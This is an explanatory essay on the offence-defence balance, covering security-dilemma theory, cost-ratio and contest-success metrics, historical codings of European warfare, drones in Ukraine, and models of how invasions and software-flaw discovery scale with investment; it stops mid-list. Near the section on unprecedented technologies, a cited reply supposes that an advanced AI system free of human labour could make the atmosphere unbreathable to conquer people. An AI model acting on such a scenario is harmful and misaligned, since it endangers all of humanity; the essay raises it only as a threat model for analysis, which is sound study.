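# The offence-defence balance of advanced technologies, and how hidden weapon development affects the ability to respond

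## What the offence-defence balance is and how it is measured

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it. Scholars of international security first used the concept to study how hard it is for one state to defeat another's army and seize its land. They now also apply it to cyberattacks and other forms of conflict. If a new technology makes attack cheaper relative to defence, possible targets must spend more, accept more risk or find another way to discourage attackers.

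Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, observe that nearly all accounts share this informal definition but otherwise differ. People who disagree about whether a technology "favours offence" are often measuring different things.

### The security dilemma

Much of the later theory builds on *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, in which Jervis (1978) asked why states that want only to keep what they have still end up arming against one another. No authority stands above states to enforce agreements, so each looks after its own safety, and many of the ways of doing so make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open was also large enough to raid a rival's coast and cut off its trade and colonies,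 whatever the British intended.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis said the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If the defence has the advantage, a state that arms adds more to its own security than it takes from its neighbour's. The neighbour can then restore its position with a smaller increase in arms, the first state can respond with a still smaller one, and the arms race gradually ends. When the offence has the advantage, even a government that does not want to expand may see attacking as the safest way to protect itself.

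Jervis noticed that this "advantage" covers two separate questions. The first, which mainly affects arms races, is whether a state has to spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second, which mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war, is whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow, given the forces both sides already have. In both cases leaders act on what they believe, and they can be wrong. European governments went to war in 1914 expecting whoever moved first to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

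### Telling offensive weapons from defensive ones

The dilemma also depends on distinguishability, meaning whether the weapons and postures that protect a state look different from those it would need for an attack. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction hopeless because, he said, it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Jervis conceded that no clean definition exists but held that many cases are clear. Fortresses and fixed guns cannot occupy a neighbour's land. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery are most useful for breaking through fortifications, as most delegates at those talks agreed. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify because they wait for enemy planes to come to them but can also support an attack. Egypt could not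 have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield.

When states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, they gain information and time. A state that relies on forts shows its neighbours that it cannot invade them, and one that starts buying weapons for an attack warns them in advance. Jervis wrote that this warning comes only if a state cannot disguise what it is acquiring and needs a fair amount of time to acquire it, which he thought was almost always the case.

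Putting the two variables together, Jervis described four possible worlds:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma persists, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

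He thought Europe before 1914 was close to the doubly dangerous world, and that most periods of history were closest to the world where offensive and defensive postures look alike but defence is easier.

Scholars still dispute whether a state's weapons reveal its intentions. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) contrasts defensive realists, who think a state's military posture may reveal what it wants, with offensive realists, who think relying on this is hopeless because aggressors have an incentive to look harmless for as long as they can. The offensive realists' worry is therefore greatest where Jervis's condition fails and preparations are easy to hide.

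### Cost ratios and first-strike advantage

The relative ease of attack and defence is usually measured in money. Sean Lynn-Jones gave the simplest version in a 1995 article quoted by Garfinkel and Dafoe. If a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defence, the balance is 3:1. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann proposed a similar ratio, the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

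Both definitions concern the cost of achieving an objective, not the price of weapons. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analyses suggested that missiles costing 20,000 dollars could destroy tanks costing half a million, and that the defence had regained its superiority. Jervis reports that further study of the war allowed no firm judgment. Comparing prices leaves out how many missiles miss and what else the attacker brings to the battlefield.

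Glaser and Kaufmann also argued for treating first-strike advantage, the gain from attacking first, as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. First-strike advantage can be large even when the cost ratio favours defence. Suppose two states are separated by mountains that make invasion prohibitively expensive, but both keep their bombers on open airfields. Whichever side bombs first can destroy the other's air force and keep its own. First-strike advantage can also be small when the cost ratio favours attack. If each state can destroy the other's cities cheaply but cannot find its missile submarines, the cost ratio for destroying cities overwhelmingly favours attack, but neither side can escape retaliation by striking first.

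### The contest success function

Lynn-Jones's 3:1 contains two assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending. The other is that an attack either succeeds or fails, and that the budgets settle which. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop both by starting from a more general object, the contest success function, which they adapt from economists who study conflict. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and S some measure of how well the attack goes. Then

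E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the success that the attacker can expect on average. For an all-or-nothing attack it is simply the probability of success. For an invasion S could equally be the area captured or its economic value. Analysts have a choice about A and D too: they can count money, military units such as armoured divisions, or the welfare that each side gives up to pay for them. Money is easiest to count. Sacrifice often matters more to strategy, since a billion dollars is a smaller burden for a rich state than for a poor one.

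The function F holds more information than a single number can, so Garfinkel and Dafoe extract two metrics from it. Their ratio-for-success fixes how much success the attacker wants, call it s, and gives the spending that this requires:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = s)

A larger value means an easier attack. The fraction is upside down compared with the older definitions, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 becomes 1/3.

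If a defence costs 1 million dollars and an attacker needs 3 million to beat it, the ratio-for-success is 1/3. If the defender later spends 10 million and the attacker then needs 50 million, the ratio falls to 1/5. The balance has moved towards defence even though nobody has invented a weapon and the function F has not changed, because the two sides have moved to another point on F. Lynn-Jones's definition rules this out, since a balance of 3:1 means that 30 million must be enough to beat 10 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition allows it, since they tie the ratio to what a particular defender has deployed. Whether the ratio rises or falls as budgets grow depends on the form of conflict.

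The other metric, success-from-a-ratio, fixes the budgets and gives the result. If the defender spends r times as much as the attacker, then

success-from-a-ratio = F(D/r, D)

When r = 1, the two sides spend equally, and the metric gives the attacker's expected success. The metric generalises a measure that Van Evera suggested for conquest in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, the probability that a determined aggressor could subdue a state with comparable resources.

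A simple formula makes the relation between the two metrics concrete. Let the probability of a successful attack be A/(A + 3D), so that a dollar of defence counts for three dollars of attack. With equal budgets the attacker succeeds one time in four. An attacker who wants an even chance must spend 3 dollars for each of the defender's, which gives a ratio-for-success of 1/3. One who wants a 90 per cent chance must spend 27, and the ratio drops to 1/27. But an attacker who is content with a 10 per cent chance needs only a third of the defender's budget, and for that attacker the ratio is 3. The weapons and the formula are identical in all three cases. A cost ratio therefore means little until its author has stated how much success it buys, and a defence that would stop an invader who needs near-certainty may do little against someone who is happy to gamble. (This formula gives the same ratios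 at every level of spending, because doubling both A and D changes nothing. The 1 million and 10 million dollar defences above follow some other function.)

### A balance for a goal and a pair of actors

The function F describes one kind of contest between particular sides, so any balance that an analyst derives from it applies only to that contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, specific to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. For example, a country can be nearly impossible to occupy but easy to bombard. Even between the same two states, the balance can depend on which one attacks. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before the First World War, pointed out that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

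After two decades of disputes over definitions, Lynn-Jones (2001) similarly argued in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* that scholars should stop looking for a single balance and accept that different balances may exist for the world, for a region and for two particular states. He also reported critics' objections to the leading definitions. Van Evera's definition includes geography, military doctrine, domestic politics and diplomacy as well as technology. Critics replied that a balance this broad cannot be measured, and that it makes the theory's main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, true by definition. They objected that Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio ignores how the two sides' forces interact and confuses the balance with power and skill.

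Writing the balance as a function answers part of this, because A and D represent differences in spending separately from how efficiently each side uses its money. But analysts still have to decide what to hold fixed. For example, if a better-trained army attacks the same fortress at the same cost and wins more often, they have to decide whether to count that as a change in the balance or only in the army.

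### Cost, probability, damage and frequency

People arguing about whether a technology favours attackers often switch between four quantities: the cost ratio, the probability that an attack succeeds, the amount of damage and the number of attacks. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into a company's computers and one in a hundred succeeds, resulting in ten break-ins. The company then improves its software, and the success rate falls to one in two hundred. But attempts also become cheaper, so the criminals make 4,000 a year and the company suffers twenty break-ins. If better backups have also cut the loss from each break-in by nine-tenths, total damage falls to a fifth of its earlier level. To calculate the cost ratio, one would also need to know what each side spent.

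The frequency of attacks is the least reliable guide of the four, because it also depends on what people want and fear. Few attacks may mean that defences work, but they may equally mean that nobody has a motive or that attackers expect punishment. Van Evera argues that war becomes likelier when conquest is easy, but scholars dispute whether the historical record supports this hypothesis. By contrast, Garfinkel and Dafoe cite James Fearon's suggestion that when attack is strong on land, the outcome of a war depends more on chance, so cautious leaders may decline to start one.

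### Deterrence is not defence

Nuclear weapons show that peace is possible without protection from attack. No state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so nuclear conflict is offence-dominant when the goal is to destroy cities, which means that equal investment achieves far more for the attacker than for the defender. Yet the nuclear powers have not attacked one another's cities. Jervis called this "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence". Defence blocks an attack or limits its harm, whereas deterrence leaves the target exposed but discourages the attacker by threatening destruction in return.

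The threat of retaliation requires a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can retaliate after a first attack. Jervis argued that when both sides have one, the situation resembles one in which defence has the advantage. Both can be secure at once, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. Security is also fairly cheap. In the 1970s the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. A rival achieves little by building more missiles, because protecting retaliatory forces costs much less than threatening them.

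Deterrence can reverse which weapons count as offensive and which as defensive. A missile shield over a country's cities would free that country to attack without fearing retaliation, so rivals have reason to treat it as a threat. This was one reason for the agreements to limit anti-missile systems, and it explains why some arms controllers opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile silos. Jervis considered submarine-launched missiles close to purely defensive. They were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not be used to hunt other submarines, so each side could build them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

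Deterrence has weaknesses that a working defence lacks. It depends on resolve, since each side has to believe that the other would risk total destruction rather than give up its vital interests. It also works only against an attacker whom the victim can identify and who minds being destroyed, whereas a wall stops an anonymous or suicidal attacker as well as any other.

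## Whether offence has tended to outpace defence

Van Evera made one of the most ambitious attempts to check against history whether offence has grown stronger relative to defence, as many people infer from the steady growth in the power of weapons. He found that the balance had shifted in both directions. Later writers have disputed how he measured these shifts, whether technology caused them, and whether they help predict the future.

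### Van Evera's coding of Europe

Van Evera calls a period offence-dominant when conquest is easier than usual, since he thinks it is almost never easier than defence. Cheap iron helped attackers because it let rulers arm large infantry forces, which could march round border forts. Cavalry helped defenders because mounted specialists were expensive, which kept armies small enough for forts to stop. Cannon later broke medieval walls, but new fortifications in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries restored the defenders' position. Revolutionary France then raised mass armies, which could pass a fort without leaving most of their men behind to besiege it.

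By 1914 defenders had trenches and machine guns, and their railways let them bring up reinforcements faster than an invader, who could not use those railways. German armoured forces overcame these defences at the start of the Second World War. After 1945 nuclear weapons made it virtually impossible for the great powers to conquer one another, so Van Evera counts them as an overwhelming gain for defence, even though they make cities easy to destroy.

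Weapons are only part of his index. He also asks whether a victim could expect allies, and what leaders believed at the time. In simplified form, his coding of the great powers runs as follows:

| Period | Military conditions favoured | Diplomacy favoured | Overall balance favoured | Leaders thought it favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Neither | Medium |
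| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
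| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Military conditions favoured attackers in only two of the eight periods, and did not increasingly favour them over time. The swing towards attackers in 1856–71 happened mainly because Britain withdrew from continental politics and Russia lost interest in keeping the balance of power to its west. Prussia could therefore fight Denmark, Austria and France one after another without facing a coalition. Weapons had little to do with the swing, since the return of mass armies helped attackers but better rifles and railways helped defenders.

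Van Evera concludes that war among the great powers correlated closely with the perceived offence-defence balance but only loosely with the real one. The gap between the perceived and real balance was widest before 1914, when leaders overestimated the strength of the offensive. In the late 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated it, so German expansion frightened them less and they did less to unite against Germany.

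He found a similar pattern in ancient China, where the number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to one in 221 BCE. Over the same period, conscript infantry replaced chariots, siege engines improved and wars became more frequent and brutal. He calls this test weak because historians know too little about the period to rule out other causes.

The European test is stronger but also limited, because Van Evera estimated the scores himself, knowing when the wars had happened. With only eight periods on one continent, the result could also easily be coincidence. His finding about exaggeration is easier to check. Since 1789 no great power has permanently lost its sovereignty, and by his count unprovoked aggressors have overrun a great power only twice, both times France, in 1870–71 and 1940. He infers that offence dominance is rare in modern times but that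 belief in it is common.

### Technology or the way armies use it

Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested the technological part of offence-defence theory on railways, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons. He accepted that a technology can occasionally favour offence or defence, but concluded that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war". This contradicts Van Evera's main result.

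Lieber later expanded the argument into a book, *War and the Engineers*. He tested whether technologies that increase mobility help attackers and whether those that increase firepower help defenders. According to Damon Coletta's review, neither rule held in Lieber's cases. Armies used their new mobility to defend as well as to attack, and attackers found ways around superior firepower, such as using cover.

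Lieber treats railways as a candidate offensive technology because they carry more men to the front and shorten mobilisation, while Van Evera counts them as defensive because they carry reinforcements to whichever sector is under attack. Railways did both, so their classification depends on which effect the analyst thinks mattered more.

Coletta objects that Lieber judges equipment separately from doctrine (how an army uses that equipment), whereas Van Evera judges the two together. The German victory of 1940 shows why doctrine matters. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that both armies had tanks. Germany put nearly all of its armour into ten divisions that could race ahead of the infantry and encircle the enemy, while France spread more of its tanks among infantry units, which limited them to walking pace.

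The political scientist Stephen Biddle built a theory on differences of this kind. In *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001) he shifted the focus from whole wars to individual operations. He thinks the best defences are usually deep, with the defender giving ground at first and keeping reserves for a counter-attack. In *Military Power* (2004) he argues that how armies use their forces matters as much to the outcome as their size or how sophisticated their technology is.

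Biddle also distinguishes between technology that favours attackers and technology that is better than an opponent's, according to a summary of his work by the Dupuy Institute, a military-history research group. People often confuse the two, but better aircraft, for example, give their owner an edge in both attack and defence. A state that conquers its neighbours with a new weapon may therefore have succeeded because it had the weapon first, and its advantage can disappear once the neighbours have it too.

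### Death rates as a measure

Maxwell Tabarrok's "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes" (2023) avoids these coding problems by looking at results, using a graph of the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varied greatly from year to year but had almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers.

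He found the same stability in computing and genome sequencing. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have neither disappeared nor come to threaten a large share of the internet's economic value. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do. He argued that attackers and defenders both gained from each of these advances, so anyone who expects the next one to upset the balance bears the burden of proof.

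The graph has a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the death rate by ten, so a rise from 1 death per 100,000 people to 100 looks like ordinary variation. The rate has moved across roughly that range, even though it shows no trend. For someone worried about a catastrophe, the size of the largest swing matters more than the trend.

Deaths do not measure the offence-defence balance. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, points out that the theory predicts more wars when offence is strong but longer ones when defence is strong. Either could raise the death rate, and the First World War was exceptionally deadly when defenders had the advantage. Deaths also depend on how many losses a population will bear before its government gives up.

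The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, far more than the four largest political units could have held in prehistory. This might suggest that conquest has become easier over the long run, but states also grow by federation and by governing large areas more effectively, so territory is also an imperfect measure.

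The deadliest wars also appear to have become worse. According to the same reply, war death rates above 100 per 100,000 people were unknown before 1600 and have occurred several times a century since. One reader answered that wars may just have become more synchronised. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population but barely affected the world total because most of the world was not fighting it, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

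In computing, defence may have gained a great deal on offence without reducing the share of value lost to crime. Codebreakers in the Second World War had a real chance of reading an enemy's encrypted messages. Today a private individual can download free software whose encryption no government is known to be able to break, though spies can still steal the key or trick its owner. Businesses moved their trade online because this kind of protection existed. Without these gains, the internet would be smaller and less valuable, and criminals might take much the same share of that value.

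The biological case is weak for a different reason. If a technology costs a thousand times more than a terrorist group can pay, the group still cannot afford it after a tenfold fall in price. Attacks might begin only once the price crosses a threshold, and small groups had been able to afford sequencing for less than a decade when Tabarrok wrote. Sequencing is also only one step in making a weapon, and a group needs a motive as well as the means.

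### Why defenders usually catch up

Tabarrok later gave an economic reason for expecting stability. The more a new weapon threatens to destroy, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it. Long-range rifles allow an assassin to fire at a president from half a kilometre away, but their invention did not lead to a lasting rise in assassinations, because bodyguards put presidents in armoured cars and behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if 10,000 dollars' worth of drones could sink an aircraft carrier worth 10 billion, the navy would not go on losing carriers, because it would buy any protection that cost less than the ships it saved.

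This is a good argument about damage, but even if it is right, the cost ratio has changed. If protecting the carrier costs 2 billion dollars, an attacker with 10,000 dollars' worth of drones has forced the navy to spend 200,000 times as much, even though no ship sinks. A poorer navy might have to give up carriers altogether. The absence of successful attacks would then be misleading, because the attackers would already have reduced what the navy could do.

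The argument also assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists and that the defender has time to adopt it. Both have often been true. Every major offensive on the Western Front failed in 1915, but by 1918 armies had found ways of attacking that worked much better. Siege cannon made medieval walls vulnerable in the early fifteenth century, and within decades Italian architects were designing fortifications that could resist cannon fire.

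Bressler and colleagues contrast these cases with the German invasions of 1940 and 1941. France fell too quickly to learn from its mistakes, partly because Paris lies close to the northern frontier. The Soviet Union lost about four million men in the second half of 1941, three million of them as prisoners, but it had enough territory to retreat into and enough people to rebuild its army. By 1943 it had learned to stop German armoured attacks with deep layers of defence. Adaptation restores the balance only if it is faster than the attack, or if enough of the defender survives to carry it out.

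### Why a middling balance can be the worst

Most of this debate takes it for granted that stronger offence makes the world worse. Bressler and colleagues built a model in which that is true only up to a point. Two identical states each divide their resources between arms and consumption, see what the other has bought and decide whether to attack. A war eliminates the loser, and the winner takes its territory and never needs arms again. If A is the attacker's arms and D the defender's, the attacker wins with probability

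mA ÷ (mA + D)

where m is the offence-defence balance. At m = 1/3 this is the formula used earlier. At m = 1 equally armed states have even chances. At m = 9 the attacker wins nine times in ten.

When m is very small, a modest army is enough to deter an attack, and both states can consume nearly everything they produce. As m rises, each has to buy more arms to deter the other. This leaves less to consume or invest, so welfare falls even though there is still peace. Eventually neither state can afford enough arms to deter the other, and they fight.

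Once m is above 1 and the states are at war, raising m further has two benefits. First, extra arms make less difference to who wins, so states that care about the present spend less on them. If both sides have equal arms and the attacker adds 10 per cent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent when m = 1, but only from 90 to 90.8 per cent when m = 9. Second, wars get shorter. In the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), so a war lasts two operations on average when m = 1 and only 1.1 when m = 9.

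A graph of welfare against m is U-shaped. Welfare is lowest in the middle, where peace requires heavy spending on arms and any war is large, long and destructive. It is highest when defence is strong, and second highest when offence is strong. Napoleon's campaigns fit the claim about the size of wars. In central Europe, where an attacker could move fast and live off the land, he invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months. Russia was much harder to invade, so in 1812 he assembled 685,000 men, most of whom died, deserted or became prisoners.

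The high right-hand side of the U depends on what counts as welfare. The model adds the two states' payoffs together, so total welfare can be high even when the loser gets nothing. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out personal liberty and the danger of a bad regime ruling everyone. They also warn that leaders often underestimate how long a war will last, as Japan did in Korea in 1592 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. If the losses from war exceed the value of the prize, attacking is never worthwhile, however strong the offence is. Bressler and colleagues think nuclear weapons may have put many of today's states in that position.

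### Drones in Ukraine

In the current war in Ukraine, both armies use small drones that carry an explosive charge, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. Each drone costs several hundred dollars, and a modern tank costs several million. As with the missiles of 1973, comparing these prices is misleading, because many drones lose their signal, miss or fail to destroy what they hit. If a drone costs 500 dollars and one in twenty destroys a vehicle, each kill costs 10,000 dollars in drones, plus the cost of the pilots and the reconnaissance that finds the targets. Even so, the exchange strongly favours the drone.

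Countermeasures have appeared quickly, as Tabarrok's argument implies, and so have ways round them. When jammers cut the radio link between pilot and drone, both armies began to fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Troops then hung nets over their supply roads to block drones. Each of these adaptations took months, whereas defences against siege cannon took decades to develop.

None of this restored rapid conquest. Russian forces attacked throughout 2024 and 2025 and gained ground slowly, with heavy losses. Soldiers have to leave cover to advance, and drones find them when they do. A weapon that makes it cheap to attack a vehicle can therefore make it harder to invade a country. The balance for destroying exposed vehicles has moved towards offence, while the balance for taking territory has, if anything, moved towards defence. Both sides have drones in large numbers, however,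 so the stalemate does not show what would happen if only one did. (Drones that one side hides near distant airfields before an attack are a separate case, because they depend on surprise.)

### Technologies without a precedent

Judging by history, a reasonable first guess is that a new weapon in the hands of ordinary states will probably help attackers in some uses and defenders in others, that leaders will misjudge which, and that rivals will copy it and look for a countermeasure. But this guess depends on conditions that a new technology might not meet. Tabarrok attributes past stability partly to the fact that attackers also have to defend themselves. A state that invents a weapon has reason to develop protection against it, because its rivals will soon have the weapon too.

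*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that an advanced AI system might not share the weaknesses of the people it attacked. For example, a system that no longer needed human labour could make the atmosphere unbreathable without much danger to itself. The reply adds that an attacker may need only a temporary advantage. Stronger neighbours have destroyed or absorbed many societies, and those societies did not benefit if the conqueror later lost its lead.

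The data also come only from civilisations that survived to keep records. No weapon that wiped out humanity could appear in a graph of past death rates, so the absence of one is weak evidence that such a weapon is impossible. Smaller disasters are better evidence. If wars often came close to destroying humanity, historians should know of several that killed a large fraction of the world's population. The worst war on the graph killed barely one per cent, which is a reason to think extinction unlikely in wars like those of the past. That figure is much weaker evidence about a conflict in which the attacker does not need the people it is fighting and is not vulnerable to its own weapons.

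## How the balance changes as both sides invest more

If two neighbouring armies both double in size, the balance between attack and defence can still shift. Garfinkel and Dafoe built two simple models, one of ground invasions and one of attacks on software, in which growth on both sides first helps the attacker and then, past a certain level, helps the defender. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

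A wall along half of a border, for example, does little good if invaders can walk round the end. A complete wall costs twice as much but protects the country far more than twice as well. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not extend along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the German plan for 1940 depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. However, more money might not have saved France if the French army had still assigned many of its tanks to support the infantry.

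Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* that the effect of growth in numbers is easier to forecast than the effect of a new weapon. They borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative change. The first dreadnought battleships were a qualitative change, and navies had to learn by trial and error how to fight with them. The change was quantitative when Britain and Germany then raced to build more of them. Analysts can study a quantitative change with a contest success function they already have.

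### Breaking through a defended front

The invasion model concerns a forward defence, in which the defender keeps most of its troops near the border and tries to stop the attacker there. Advancing soldiers are exposed while defenders can stay behind cover, so the attacker needs superior numbers to break through. A traditional rule of thumb puts the necessary ratio at 3 to 1. This ratio applies where the fighting happens, so an attacker with an army no larger than the defender's can still reach it by massing troops at one point. But only so many troops can usefully crowd together, because they block one another's movement and become an easy target for artillery.

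The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a minimum number of troops for each stretch of front. If the defender has fewer, the attacker can concentrate on the gaps. Analysts such as John Mearsheimer later used this idea to estimate how large a force NATO needed to stop a Soviet invasion.

Garfinkel and Dafoe turn the argument into a formula with four simplifying assumptions:

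- To break through at a point, the attacker must destroy the whole force there, and each side's losses are proportional to the size of the other's force.
- All points on the front are alike.
- No reinforcements arrive during a battle.
- The defender cannot predict where the attack will come, and both sides distribute their troops as well as they can.

It follows that the defender should spread its troops evenly, while the attacker should mass as many as possible at as few points as possible. Let N be the number of points, M the most troops that can usefully fight at one point, and B the ratio needed to break through. If the attacker has enough troops to fill a whole number of points, the expected size of the force that gets through is

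E[S] = (A/M) × (M − B × D/N)

or zero if the bracket is negative. A/M is the number of points the attacker can fill, and the bracket is what survives at each.

Garfinkel and Dafoe plot an example with ten points of attack, where the attacker needs a 2 to 1 advantage to break through. One unit of troops is the most that an army can fit at one point. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point, so the attacker loses 0.2 units breaking through and gets 0.8 across. With two or three units each, the attacker gets 1.2 across. With four, this falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero. At five units, the defender fills each point to half its capacity, so the attacker can fit just enough troops there to match the 2 to 1 ratio and has none left to send across.

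The ratio of attacking units needed to defending units changes just as sharply. To get one unit across, the attacker needs 1.8 units if the defender has 2 and 10 units if the defender has 4.5, while no army is large enough if the defender has 5.

Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds when they allow for reinforcements and more realistic losses. Biddle and colleagues had found the same pattern in 1991 using a much more detailed model with several dozen parameters. The result depends more on the assumption about surprise. If drones or satellites reveal where the attacker is gathering, the defender can move troops there, and even a small army may be able to hold a long front.

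The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 show how much an attacker may depend on surprise. A long deception campaign made the German army guard many possible landing sites, which let the Allies outnumber the defenders on the beaches they chose. Even so, the Allies suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders, and congestion on Sword Beach suggests that few more troops could usefully have landed there. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that Germany could have defended every plausible site more easily if both sides had had much larger forces, and that the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims if both forces had been much smaller.

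### Finding flaws in software

The software model is about zero days, which are flaws that an attacker has discovered but the software's developers and users do not know about. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility used four of them in the Windows operating system. Attackers search for flaws to use, while defenders try to find and fix them. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing a system as a single defender.

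They assume that what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until none are left. If N is the number of flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect to hold

E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

zero days, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender has missed.

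Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. A flaw is useful to the attacker if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p). The attacker therefore has 100p(1 − p) useful flaws on average, which is 9 when p = 0.1, 25 when p = 0.5 and 9 again when p = 0.9. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the same result when A and D are both 100p.

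The low end of this curve fits the security researcher Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that searching for flaws does little to disarm attackers, because they are unlikely to have found the same flaw that a defender finds. In the illustration, a defender who finds 10 of the 100 flaws removes only a tenth of the attacker's collection, while one who finds 90 removes nine-tenths of it.

The average number of flaws can give a misleading impression of safety, however, since an attacker may need only one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), from an industry body, builds its model on this asymmetry. On the other hand, Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that some attacks need several flaws at once, as Stuxnet did. Suppose the same 100 flaws are divided equally among four layers of protection, and the attacker has to get through all four:

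| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws unknown to the defender | Chance that the attacker has at least one | Chance that the attacker has one in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% | over 99% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% | 0.2% |

If an attacker needs only one flaw, the defender is still more likely than not to be vulnerable after both sides have found 99 per cent of the flaws. With four layers of defence, the same amount of searching makes the system almost safe. How soon defenders benefit from growing investment therefore depends on how the system is built and how many flaws they find.

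The assumption that discoveries are independent is probably too favourable to attackers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found signs that developers catch the easy flaws before a stable release. When some flaws are easier to find than others, the two sides tend to find the same ones. For example, if each side finds 50 easy flaws with probability 0.9 and 50 hard ones with probability 0.1, each still finds half of the total on average, but the attacker finds only 9 that the defender misses, compared with 25 if all the flaws were equally easy to find.

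Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools might increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, which would help defenders. The evidence so far is thin. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three AI models searched for six flaws linked to another model. Each made 18 attempts, and they found the target flaw in 5, 1 and 0 of those attempts, respectively. This could mean that different models find different flaws, or only that these three were not good enough at searching.

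Assuming that discovery is proportional to effort favours defenders too much, because flaws usually get harder to find. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as a power law, R = Cn^(−α), where n is the number of attempts so far, C sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly the search gets harder. If α is 1, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 yields about as many new flaws as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The rate never falls to zero, so some flaws come to light only after a very long time. Defenders might eventually cover everything, but only with more effort than anyone can put in.

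### When to expect the pattern

The front line and the software are both examples of an attack surface, the set of all the points at which an attacker could strike. While investment is low, the defender leaves many of these points thinly covered or uncovered, and a growing attacker can exploit more of the gaps. As investment rises further, the defender runs out of gaps to fill. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

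- Local defence superiority: where the defender has covered a point as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point this fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one point.
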